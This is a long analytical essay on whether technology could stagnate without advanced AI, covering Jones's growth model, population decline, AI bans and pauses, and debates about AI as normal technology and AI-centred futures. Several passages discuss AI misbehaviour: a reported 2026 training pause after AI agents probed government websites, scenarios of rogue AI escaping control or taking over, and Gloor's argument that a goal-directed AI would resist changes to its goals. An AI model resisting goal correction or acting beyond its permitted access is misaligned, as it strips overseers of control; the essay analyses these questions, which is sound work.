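If AI never gets good enough to replace human researchers, new ideas will have to come from people, and the number of people may soon start to fall. Economists have modeled how this would affect growth, and their work is the most detailed account of how technology could stall before anyone builds superintelligence. Technology could also stall because AI turns out to be too difficult to build or because governments ban it permanently. Any such stagnation might eventually end, so its likely length matters as much as its cause.

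### Three paths for population

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Growth in this model comes from people having ideas, but it lasts only if the number of people having them keeps rising. Knowledge grows at the rate

g = αN^λ / A^β

A is the stock of knowledge, N is the number of people (each of whom occasionally has an idea while working) and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the number of people doubles the rate of new ideas, and less than 1 if people partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, as in the test for accelerating growth.

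Multiplying both sides by A^β gives gA^β = αN^λ. This means that a year of research by a given number of people always adds the same amount to A^β, however much they already know. Let R be all the research done from now on, measured in years of work by today's population, and let g₀ be today's growth rate. If λ is 1, then

A/A₀ = (1 + βg₀R)^(1/β)

In the table, β is 3 and knowledge initially grows by 1 per cent a year. Each cell gives the stock of knowledge as a multiple of today's, followed by its growth rate.

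| Years from now | Population grows 1% a year | Population stays constant | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| 100 | 1.8 (0.44%) | 1.6 (0.25%) | 1.4 (0.13%) |
| 500 | 7.6 (0.33%) | 2.5 (0.06%) | 1.6 (0.002%) |
| 1,000 | 40 (0.33%) | 3.1 (0.03%) | 1.6 (almost 0) |

With a growing population, growth settles at a steady rate. For g to stay constant, N^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth rate is λ times the population growth rate, divided by β. Here that is a third of 1 per cent, well below the starting rate. Rich countries have grown faster than this partly because a rising share of their workers do research, and that share can't rise indefinitely. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* mentions a rough calculation by Jones in which temporary sources account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in the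 United States since the 1950s. If that is right, much of today's growth would fade even without a fall in population.

In the model, a constant population adds to knowledge forever, but more and more slowly. After a thousand years, people know about three times as much as they do now, and growth is too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. This meets the definition of stagnation, although knowledge has no upper limit.

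With a shrinking population, there is a ceiling. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research amounts to 100 years of work by today's population. Setting R at 100 gives a ceiling of 1.59, the level a constant population reaches after a century. Jones puts the ceiling for income per person at 60 to 90 per cent above today's level, depending on which estimates of λ and β he uses. In an older kind of model he considers, where ideas don't get harder to find, income still levels off at about 2.7 times its present level.

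Jones reports that knowledge gets halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years. Those figures seem to be for a population that shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. He uses a rate of 1 per cent to calculate the ceiling, and at that rate his formula gives 49 to 73 years.

He calls this outcome the Empty Planet. If the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, about 370,000 people would be left after a thousand years and nobody after roughly 2,300. Either something stops the decline or humanity dies out, so a shrinking population could cause many centuries of stagnation but not a permanent plateau.

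### How fast ideas are getting harder to find

The model produces these results only if β is well above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated β for the American economy and for particular technologies. It defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. For the whole economy, it measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain. It calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers.

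Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research productivity, which is growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the rise in research effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At this pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. The implied value of β is 3.4.

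Research productivity fell in most of the case studies. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, for new drugs, and in more than 85 per cent of the firms studied. For cotton, it rose on one of the two measures used.

Some critics think this standard is too demanding. An essay published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, illustrates the dispute with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields went from roughly 100 bushels to 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5 per cent of the yield to 1 per cent. Bloom and colleagues would count the falling percentage as ideas getting harder to find, but their critics say it doesn't show this, because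 constant effort still produced a constant gain.

For the question of stagnation, this is largely a matter of wording. When β is 1, the equation gives a constant gain from constant effort, and percentage growth still fades if the number of researchers stops rising. How far the true value of β is above 1 matters more. If growth starts at 1 per cent and the population stays constant, knowledge after a thousand years would be 11 times today's level with β at 1, compared with about three times with β at 3.

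Research productivity may also have fallen for other reasons. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may be doing more research to protect their market position, or that cuts to publicly funded basic research may have contributed. Governments could address either cause. If these causes explain much of the fall, β is lower than 3.4 and the ceiling is higher.

### Whether the population will shrink

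The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects that it will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. These projections, still the UN's flagship ones in October 2026, give an 80 per cent chance that the population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries the figure is below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration.

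This is good evidence that population growth will stop, but weaker evidence for the Empty Planet. The projection for 2100 is 10.2 billion, only about 1 per cent below the peak. Countries that do little research today could also train many more scientists while the population is flat or falling. If that made the world's research effort ten times larger and it then shrank by 1 per cent a year, knowledge would level off at 3.1 times today's level instead of 1.6. The economic route therefore probably leads to stagnation after this century, so AI has at least several decades to arrive first.

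A long population decline of 1 per cent a year is nevertheless quite possible. Jones cites fertility of 1.6 children per woman in Germany and 1.8 in the United States. If generations last 30 years, the world's population would shrink by about 0.9 per cent a year at German fertility and about 0.5 per cent at American fertility.

Governments could try to raise the birth rate, but Jones finds that they might leave it too late. Parents in his model have fewer children than would be best for everyone, because they don't count the benefit that other people get from their children's ideas. If governments correct for this early enough, population and living standards both grow for ever. If they wait too long, the population is so small and the stock of knowledge so large that one more person adds very little to the growth of knowledge, and even the policy that maximises welfare eventually lets the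 population shrink. In Jones's calibration, this happens once productivity growth has fallen below 0.1 per cent a year. In the simple model above, growth takes about 165 years to slow from 1 per cent to that level if the population falls by half a per cent a year, so governments would have a long time to change policy. Even after that, a society that simply wants more children could still have them, because Jones's result only describes what a welfare-maximising government would choose.

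Besides AI, Jones mentions two other ways out of stagnation. Medicine might reduce deaths so much that the population grows despite low fertility, or groups that have many children might come to make up most of humanity. The second could happen quickly. If 1 per cent of people belonged to communities that grew by 2 per cent a year while everyone else declined by 1 per cent a year, those communities would be half the world's population in about 150 years. This assumes that their children stay and have large families themselves, which is doubtful.

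The model predicts that living standards will level off, but they would fall if each generation forgot some of what the last one knew, because a shrinking population couldn't replace all of it. Some civilisations have lost important techniques as they declined. Jones thinks modern ways of storing knowledge may prevent this, but a recorded technique may still be hard to use when nobody has practised it for generations.

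### If AI is too difficult

Superintelligence could be physically possible but still too hard to build. Bostrom argues that a large number of difficult steps would not explain a permanent plateau, because people could take them one at a time over thousands of years. A permanent plateau would require every route to run through some enormously complicated system that nobody could build by trial and error or test piece by piece. He considers this unlikely, since it would have to be true of biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. It seems especially doubtful for AI, because developers now build AI systems largely through automated trial and error.

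His reply assumes that people will keep doing research for as long as the problem takes, but a shrinking population might not. Suppose superintelligence required general technology to be twice as advanced as it is today. In the simple model, a constant population would reach that level in about 230 years. A population that shrank by 1 per cent a year would never reach it, because its knowledge would level off at 1.6 times today's.

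But averages for the whole economy may greatly overstate this problem. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at only 0.2 for computer chips, the mildest diminishing returns of any field they could measure this way. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because so many more people worked on them. Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year, and by the same formula, another 100 years' worth of research at today's level would multiply it about 33,000 times, if physics allowed. A population shrinking by 1 per cent a year would do that much research in total if the share working on chips stayed the same. So living standards could stagnate for centuries while computing kept improving enough to make AI possible.

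### Bans and pauses

People could also decide not to build superintelligence. For a worldwide ban to have even a 50 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly chance of failure would have to stay below about 0.007 per cent. Bostrom asks how enough people would come to want such a restriction, given the present momentum of research. A severe AI disaster might persuade them, but later generations would have to remain convinced by it.

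A ban on superintelligence could lead to stagnation if the population were also shrinking and the ban covered the AI systems that might otherwise do research in people's place. The ban alone wouldn't stop progress in medicine, energy or materials. A broad ban combined with a shrinking population seems a more plausible cause of a long stagnation than a decision to give up technology altogether.

The pauses of 2026 were on a very different scale. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September it paused training again, and would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

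A pause in AI development would lead to stagnation instead of advanced AI only if it turned into a restriction that lasted for centuries. A company that pauses for a few weeks keeps its staff, computers and knowledge, and its competitors can carry on. Even if every developer in the world stopped for ten years, research elsewhere would continue and AI would arrive somewhat later, though a pause like that could matter a great deal for safety.

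### What stagnation might do to society

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that falling birth rates will slow technological progress. He worries that humanity could get stuck at a point where it can make engineered pathogens and other weapons capable of killing almost everyone but hasn't developed good defences against them. Even a small annual risk would add up. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of such a catastrophe is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

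The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critical review of the book, describes stagnation as a terrifying prospect for MacAskill. Whether it should be depends on what further progress would bring, since new technology can create dangers as well as defences. Suppose progress brings 50 years with a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, followed by lasting safety. The total risk is about 22 per cent, much less than in the thousand years of stagnation, even though each dangerous year is five times as risky. But if safety never comes, moving faster doesn't help. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on defences eventually catching up, which is plausible for pathogens but much less certain for technology in general.

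He also thinks stagnation could change people's values. In a passage quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), he says that people in a stagnant world would have less economic reason to engage in critical thinking and science, and that such a world would favour hierarchy and conformity instead. As a possible precedent, he mentions the hypothesis that the Islamic Golden Age ended partly because an anti-scientific religious ideology helped political elites hold on to power. This is only one hypothesis about one region, and science continued elsewhere, but it suggests how stagnation could prolong itself by producing rulers who benefit from it.

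### Whether it would end

Past stagnation was regional. Bostrom observes that some regions stood still or went backwards for long periods while technology advanced overall. Outsiders could overtake a stagnant society or bring it new techniques. A worldwide stagnation would have no such outsiders, but any one country could end it by starting to advance again.

The outcome depends on whether progress restarts before something kills everyone. Suppose that in each year of stagnation there is a 0.2 per cent chance that progress restarts and produces AI, and a 0.05 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct. Most years, neither happens and the same two chances apply again the next year. Eventually one of them does happen, and the probability that it is AI is

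0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 80 per cent

This probability depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates were a tenth as large, it would still be 80 per cent, but stagnation would last an average of 4,000 years instead of 400. At the original rates, stagnation would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting more than a thousand years.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the rates never change, so a society that has stagnated for 800 years is as likely to restart next year as one that has just stopped growing. The chance of a restart would instead fall over time if people lost scientific skills, used up easily accessible resources or came to accept rulers opposed to change. Suppose the yearly chance of a restart that leads to AI begins at 0.2 per cent but halves every thousand years, while the risk of extinction stays the same. The probability that AI comes before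 extinction then drops to 73 per cent. If the yearly chance halves every 200 years, the probability is only 39 per cent. Even with no risk of extinction, the probability of ever restarting would in that case be only about 44 per cent, because the yearly chance shrinks so quickly.

Uncertainty about the rate also matters, even if the rate never changes. Suppose the yearly chance of a restart is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. AI would have a 95 per cent chance of coming first at the higher rate and a 17 per cent chance at the lower, which average to 56 per cent. Averaging the two rates before calculating the probability would wrongly give 91 per cent. If the stagnation had already lasted 500 years, the lower rate would be much more likely, and the probability would fall to about 17 per cent.

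The number of independent societies also matters. If ten countries each have a 0.02 per cent yearly chance, their combined chance is about 0.2 per cent, the rate in the original example. A single world government with the same 0.02 per cent chance as one of those countries would lower the probability of AI coming first to 29 per cent. Central control might also reduce the risk of extinction, for example by preventing wars, which would raise that probability again.

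Stagnation could last for hundreds of thousands of years only if the risk of extinction were very low and the chance of progress restarting were even lower.

### Whether a future without AI is a catastrophe

Some people who give great weight to the far future argue that never developing advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe. They imagine humanity surviving on Earth for another 100,000 years, with lives about as good as today's, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills everyone. People would never settle other stars and might achieve only a billionth of what was possible. They conclude that this outcome is hardly better than extinction this century when compared with a future that achieves half of what was possible, and that a ban on AI would therefore lose almost all the value it was meant to protect.

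Under the definition of existential catastrophe, stagnation counts only if the loss is permanent. If stagnation lasts 400 years and then gives way to a good future of a billion years, the delay reduces the total value by less than a millionth. In the example with constant rates, four out of five periods of stagnation end with the arrival of advanced AI, although the AI may turn out badly.

The argument also assumes that people can't do without advanced AI. AI would speed up research, and coordinating settlements across many star systems might be impossible without it. But defending the Earth against asteroids mainly requires finding them early and launching spacecraft, and a society that kept making slow progress for thousands of years might manage much more than that. Its chances of a very large future could be lower than with AI, but that doesn't mean it has none.

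The comparison also assumes that value grows roughly in proportion to the number of good lives, so that 100,000 years of decent human life count for almost nothing next to a settled galaxy. Many people would reject that assumption. Those who care mainly about preventing suffering, as Gloor and Vinding do, might even prefer the smaller future if they expected a settled galaxy to contain far more misery.

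The argument is most useful as a warning about permanent pauses. If a worldwide pause had a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, and permanent stagnation were as bad as extinction, the pause would have to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1 percentage point to be worth the risk. If four out of five apparently permanent bans would eventually be followed by a good AI-centred future, the required reduction would fall to about 0.2 percentage points.

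## Futures that are neither stagnation nor centred on AI

The two-futures argument would fail if technology could keep advancing for a very long time without AI becoming the main influence on events. The four main proposals for how this might happen are that AI is an important but ordinary technology, that growth stays slow for centuries, that biotechnology makes people much more capable, and that people settle space themselves with advanced tools. Any of these could describe the next hundred years, but the argument is about a far longer period, so it matters how long each could last and what would follow it.

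### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI should be treated like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, and they think people will be able to steer the changes.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the products, for example by making simple apps. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay is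 enormously expensive.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI's capabilities improve quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone less sympathetic either. This is consistent, but it means that news about what AI can do hardly counts for or against their view, while evidence about how people use AI counts for much more.

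They don't say how long the ordinary period would last. "What comes after it? We do not know," they write, adding that trying to predict computers at the start of the industrial revolution would have been useless. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project guesses from this comparison that they have 50 to 100 years in mind, roughly the gap between industrialisation and electrification. A commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* thinks Narayanan expects gradual progress to systems that could run a whole company without human input, but isn't sure. On that reading, the ordinary period still leads to a future centred on AI, but more slowly than many people expect.

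Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, which would allow the ordinary period to last. If no AI could ever do much better than people with good tools, people might stay in charge permanently while technology kept improving. This future would still technically belong to the branch of the two-futures argument where development ceases, because technology would eventually reach its physical limits without anyone having built superintelligence. But that branch would then include both a rich civilisation that has developed everything it can and one that got stuck near today's level, which are very different futures.

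### Whether AI could stay ordinary

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In a 2025 reply, the group said it expected AI to start repeatedly improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to end up with abilities that would make then-current estimates of its limits irrelevant.

Some of the dispute is about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before. The figures probably differ because the researchers asked different groups of doctors and counted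 different things as clinical decisions.

This disagreement matters less for the far future than it seems to. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and doesn't require hospitals to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using their own products. If they built superintelligence, it could help them get past the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to remove bureaucratic requirements.

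In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, and an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In 2025 they thought AI research was nowhere near achieving self-improvement. By May 2026, Reed (2026) wrote in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems were starting to build themselves, although he too argues that automating AI research isn't enough for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

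Outside bottlenecks are a good reason to expect superintelligence to be delayed, but not to expect that it will never arrive. If building it required fifty years of slow experiments on people and organisations, it would arrive fifty years later. The AI Futures Project also doubts that the bottlenecks are as fixed as they look. Engineers needed more than two decades to develop self-driving cars, partly because safety concerns limited how quickly the cars could gather experience on real roads. Yet some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The limit on AI might therefore be how much it learns from each hour of experience, which could improve.

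AI would stay ordinary permanently only if there were a ceiling on what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people with simple software at forecasting elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The AI Futures Project answers that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, but the best amateur forecasters later beat the pundits, and teams of those amateurs did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misunderstands their claim, which is only that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation. They don't think biology fixes human ability, since people improve with better tools and data, including AI.

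They may be right about elections, and their critics agree that forecasting is a well-chosen example. But a limit on forecasting doesn't imply one on engineering, weapons design or AI research. Counting AI as one of people's tools also doesn't show who is in charge, since a team of one person and a thousand AI systems might match any AI working alone while the person contributes almost nothing.

The same disagreement affects views on whether people could keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do this through measures such as auditing and monitoring, without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, and that it doesn't seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable early on and might work indefinitely if AI never became very capable, but doubts that AI's capabilities will stay limited. In September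 2026, OpenAI paused training after its agents had probed government websites. This suggests that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, though OpenAI did notice the problem and stop.

So far the economic data fit the view that AI is an ordinary technology. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in 2026 that, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American unemployment was below 5 per cent, growth was average, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from the same year, objects that the effects may be gradual only at first. The objection is reasonable, because an accelerating economy can look ordinary for a couple of decades before it takes off.

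Narayanan and Kapoor warn against seeking a compromise between their view and that of *AI 2027*. Each view rests on its own account of how technology affects society, and they think mixing the two risks inconsistency. If they are wrong, they expect to be entirely wrong. But they also say someone could coherently accept their economic arguments and reject the ones about safety. That person would expect AI to spread slowly but people to lose control of it eventually, which would still lead to an AI-centred future.

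### Dickens's case against a middle

Michael Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, argues that only two futures are plausible. In the first, AI progress slows, either because it reaches a natural limit or because people stop building AI until they know how to make it safe. In the second, superintelligent AI makes the future radically strange. He wrote this for animal welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AI to solve the technical problems of growing meat without animals while farming lobbies keep blocking its sale.

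Dickens thinks this expectation is inconsistent. An AI that could do everything people do would replace lobbyists, campaigners and policy experts as well as food scientists, so it would be strange to predict that it will transform laboratory research but leave politics unchanged. He expects unemployment close to 100 per cent and the end of the present political order even if AI never surpasses a very capable human.

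To show how quickly such an AI could change the world, he supposes that it works 100 times as fast as people do, so it could make 500 years of technological progress in about five. He admits that a smarter AI might need less time, but also that the progress could take longer because some work can't be done in parallel. If a tenth of the 500 years went on experiments that nobody could speed up, the same progress would take about 55 years. People would have much longer to adapt, but the change would still be very quick on the scale of the far future.

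A commenter called titotal objected that Dickens seems to assume that every technology anyone has proposed will arrive soon after AI does. A person in 1965 would have been surprised by a future with immensely powerful pocket computers but no human travel beyond the moon. Another commenter, Hazo, pointed out that if AI does what people want, people might still want meat from farmed animals. Many already prefer food that seems natural, and AI might strengthen that preference.

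Hazo's objection shows that a future can be AI-centred without being strange in every respect. Farms could survive because people asked a superintelligence to leave the farms alone. Their survival would depend on the AI, so this isn't a middle future, but it counts against Dickens's claim that factory farming couldn't coexist with transformative AI. Dickens replied to similar comments that he mainly wanted to criticise people who predict both revolutionary AI and an otherwise unchanged society. He thinks it is reasonable to plan for a world without such AI, or to leave AI out of one's plans because it is too unpredictable.

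His claim also doesn't establish the two-futures argument, because his branches differ from its two futures. His first branch includes worlds that stagnate, worlds that build superintelligence later and worlds that do neither. AI progress could slow while medicine, energy and the rest of the economy kept advancing for centuries. And if people stopped developing AI only until they knew how to make it safe, they might then build superintelligence.

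### Slow growth for centuries

A world without advanced AI could continue to improve slowly for a long time before reaching physical limits. If output grew by 0.1 per cent a year, it would take about 160,000 years to multiply by the number of atoms in the galaxy.

Vinding gives some reasons to expect slow growth. Most machines and power plants already achieve between 15 and 40 per cent of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so people can't double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Computers have improved exponentially for decades, while economic growth has stayed steady or declined a little. He also stresses physical bottlenecks such as mining and transport. These points are stronger evidence against a sudden explosion in growth than against continued growth, because people could build more machines and collect more energy even if each machine were already as efficient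 as possible.

Slow growth is hard to sustain. In Jones's model, with the values used earlier, knowledge grows a third as fast as the population, so growth of 0.1 per cent a year requires the population to grow by 0.3 per cent a year. After a thousand years there would be about 160 billion people, 20 times as many as today. After ten thousand years there would be ten trillion times as many, which is impossible on Earth. If the population levelled off instead, growth would fade until it met the definition of stagnation. AI could keep growth going by doing research, but only if it became good enough to do much of the work, which would bring the world closer to superintelligence.

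Slow growth also compounds. At 0.1 per cent a year, technology would be ten times as advanced in about 2,300 years and 22,000 times as advanced in 10,000. Such a world would never be able to build superintelligence only if even this much progress weren't enough. People might be able to build it and still refuse to, but their ban would have to last as long as the growth did. Centuries of slow growth are quite plausible, but they most likely end with growth fading away or with somebody building superintelligence.

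### Biologically enhanced humans

People might also use genetic engineering, drugs or other biological methods to make themselves much more intelligent. Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk offers some support for this, although he is arguing for the importance of AI. He quotes Bostrom's remark that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they were the first to do so. If so, much greater intelligence than ours is possible, and biological methods might achieve some of that increase.

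For enhanced humans to dominate the future, enhancement would have to be powerful, and machines would have to remain less capable or stay under control. The slow pace of genetic enhancement makes this difficult. If genetic methods raised average IQ by a hypothetical 10 points per 30-year generation, a gain of 50 points would take 150 years, during which engineers could replace their AI systems many times. Enhanced brains would still be made of neurons, so they would keep much of the disadvantage in speed and ease of copying that Gloor sees in human brains.

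A more intelligent population wouldn't transform the world immediately either. Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would be no faster, and they would have no more energy available than the day before. They could improve their technology sooner than we could, but that includes AI, so enhanced humans would probably build superintelligence earlier too, unless they decided against it.

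Cognitively enhanced people might well decide against building superintelligence. They might understand the dangers better and be better at keeping agreements, and they would give up less by banning it because biotechnology would offer another way to make progress. That could produce a lasting future with technology far beyond today's and biological minds in charge, which fits neither stagnation nor an AI-centred future as people usually imagine them. It would require both successful enhancement and permanent restraint. Enhancement might make restraint more likely, but the restraint would still have to last for thousands of generations.

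### People settling space

Of these futures, human-led space settlement could last longest, potentially for billions of years. Vinding raises it in response to Gloor's claim that most expected future suffering lies in scenarios where superintelligent AI settles space. He thinks humans are much more likely to lead such an expansion than a rogue AI (one that has escaped human control), and he sees no reason why a human-led expansion should be smaller or contain less suffering. It could begin with a growth race between the United States and China that spreads beyond Earth.

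He thinks rogue AI is unlikely to lead the expansion mainly because it would first have to overpower the rest of civilisation. People would have their own specialised software, more information and most of the world's machines. He finds it hard to see how one system could become more powerful than all of that, and he illustrates his doubts about Gloor's scenario by multiplying eight mostly low probabilities. This is a strong argument against a single machine suddenly taking over, but a weaker one against a gradual transfer of control in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it makes better ones.

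Gloor had apparently considered human-led settlement before Vinding wrote his critique. In a footnote, Gloor says that AI would spread through space faster and more efficiently than humans or posthumans with less developed technology, and would therefore carry out far more computation in total. Vinding rejects the argument from speed. He thinks people with purpose-built tools should be able to make spaceships about as fast as an AI could, so he expects both kinds of expansion to converge on the best possible method fairly soon by cosmic standards.

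How much the "less developed technology" in Gloor's footnote matters depends on whether the gap is temporary or permanent. A temporary gap would hardly matter. Ships travelling at half the speed of light would need roughly 150,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy, so a human civilisation that took an extra thousand years to develop them would get there less than 1 per cent later, and could then stay for billions of years. A permanent gap would matter a great deal. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation expanding at half the speed would reach only an eighth of the volume in the same time.

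Living passengers could create a permanent gap, since they need air, food and protection from radiation, which make a ship heavier. People could avoid the problem by sending machines ahead. But a message from Earth would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and tens of thousands of years to reach much of the galaxy. The machines would have to make their own decisions, so people could direct them mainly by choosing their goals in advance. Human-led settlement would then depend on the reliability of an AI's goals, as Gloor's AI scenarios do.

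Humans and AIs could also expand differently because they want different things. People might leave most planets untouched, while an AI might turn everything it reached into computers. Vinding answers that evolution would favour the humans who most wanted to expand, so they would do most of the settling. This seems likely if groups can leave freely, but a government strong enough to control departures could prevent it.

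Comparing human-led settlement with a rogue AI also leaves out a superintelligence that does what people want. Gloor counts that as an AI scenario, though it might look just like people settling space with advanced tools. Human-led settlement is an alternative to an AI-centred future only if specialised tools are good enough for the job and no AI more capable than people makes the important decisions. Nothing in physics rules this out, but people would have to avoid building or relying on more general systems for as long as the expansion lasted, even when those systems could do the work better.

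### What counts as AI-centred

Whether these futures count as AI-centred depends partly on the definition. Gloor defines his subject broadly, as futures where "some outgrowth of information technology" has replaced biological human minds as the dominant force. This outgrowth may be combined with biotechnology and may be spread over many systems. The narrow definition requires one or a few AI systems with fixed goals to take control. The table shows how much the choice of definition matters.

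| Future | AI-centred in the broad sense? | AI-centred in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI takes control and keeps its goals | Yes | Yes |
| Many competing AI systems run the economy | Yes | No |
| Self-directing machines settle space with goals people gave them | Probably | Only if a few systems are in control |
| People settle space with specialised tools | No | No |
| Enhanced humans ban superintelligence | No | No |
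| AI remains an ordinary technology | No | No |

Vinding accuses Gloor of switching between the two senses. Vinding finds it very plausible that recognisably biological humans won't control the far future. But he thinks telling people to influence such a future is hardly different from telling them to influence the long-term future. It doesn't follow that they should try to shape the goals of a few AI systems. Yet most of Gloor's essay concerns a rapid software-driven takeover, and his case for prioritising AI depends on a superintelligence preserving its goals.

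The criticism is largely right, although Gloor does say that the best strategy might be a broad one and that the question needs more study. Every future that is AI-centred in the narrow sense is also AI-centred in the broad sense, so the narrow sense can't be more probable. Suppose somebody gives the broad sense a probability of 80 per cent and the narrow sense 10 per cent. They would have to use the 10 per cent to justify work that would help only if one system took control. They could use the 80 per cent for work that helps across many kinds of AI future, but such work is harder to identify because those futures have so little in common.

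Gloor treats whole brain emulation as a backup route to AI, in which copied researchers would design a better mind. Emulations are software, so a world they dominated would be AI-centred in the broad sense. But each emulation would begin with a particular person's memories and values, and people's values are often vague and change over time. A society of billions of emulations therefore wouldn't be AI-centred in the narrow sense, unless a few of them seized power.

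Preparing for a society of copied human brains would take very different work from preparing for a single AI with fixed goals. People might ask whose brains to copy first, who would own the copies, and whether an employer could delete a copy at the end of a project. Elections would need new rules if one voter could make a million copies of herself overnight. Research on how to specify an AI's goals wouldn't answer many of these questions.

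Vinding doubts that brain emulation will work. A single scan might not capture how a living brain changes, and a digital computer might be unable to simulate the brain's physical complexity. He also mentions the binding problem, which is how separate processes in the brain make up a unified experience. That problem bears mainly on whether an emulation would be conscious, and even an unconscious emulation could transform the economy if it did research as well as the original person. He suspects that some enthusiasts believe in emulation because they hope it will save them from death, which is a reason to check their estimates but not evidence that the technology is impossible.

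Even if emulation works, anything more intelligent might come only after a lot of economic growth. Vinding cites Hanson's view that an emulation economy would double in size many times before it produced software better than the emulations. That growth could be fast, though. Ten doublings would take ten years in an economy that doubled every year, but less than a year in one that doubled every month. The emulations might then face the same choice about superintelligence that people face now, with much less calendar time to make it.

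Emulation also makes human-led settlement of space harder to distinguish from AI-led settlement. Emulated astronauts wouldn't need air or food, so their ships could be as light and fast as any an AI would build. This supports Vinding's claim that the two kinds of expansion would converge. Anyone who regards emulations as people would call this settlement human-led, but it is also an AI-centred future in the broad sense.

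## Why AI-centred futures might hold most of what is at stake

AI-centred futures could deserve most of the attention even if they aren't especially likely, because more might depend on how they turn out. Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an AI could keep its goals fixed for millions or billions of years, whereas the goals of human institutions drift. It also argues that an AI that settled space would apply its goals to far more matter and energy than anyone could use on Earth.

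### Stable goals and a much larger scale

The argument for stability is that a goal-directed system would judge every action by its current goal, including changing that goal. An AI that cared only about minimising spam would expect more spam if it came to care about something else, so it would resist the change. Human institutions are much less reliable at preserving goals. Gloor grants that the US Constitution still matters after more than two centuries, and that the founders of the League of Nations influenced the United Nations. But he expects that, without AI, most of what people achieve now will be diluted as societies change or collapse.

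One argument for the scale of AI-centred futures is that more resources help with almost any goal. Gloor thinks an AI that was 99.99 per cent sure it had reached its goal might use the computing power of a whole galaxy to become 99.991 per cent sure. He expects this because AI systems tend to be maximisers, like a chess program that searches for the best move, while people usually settle for something good enough. He wrote this in 2016, and the prediction is weaker for AI in general now because the language models that have since led the field don't pursue one fixed goal as a chess program does. But people could instruct an AI to settle space, and the scale would be just as large.

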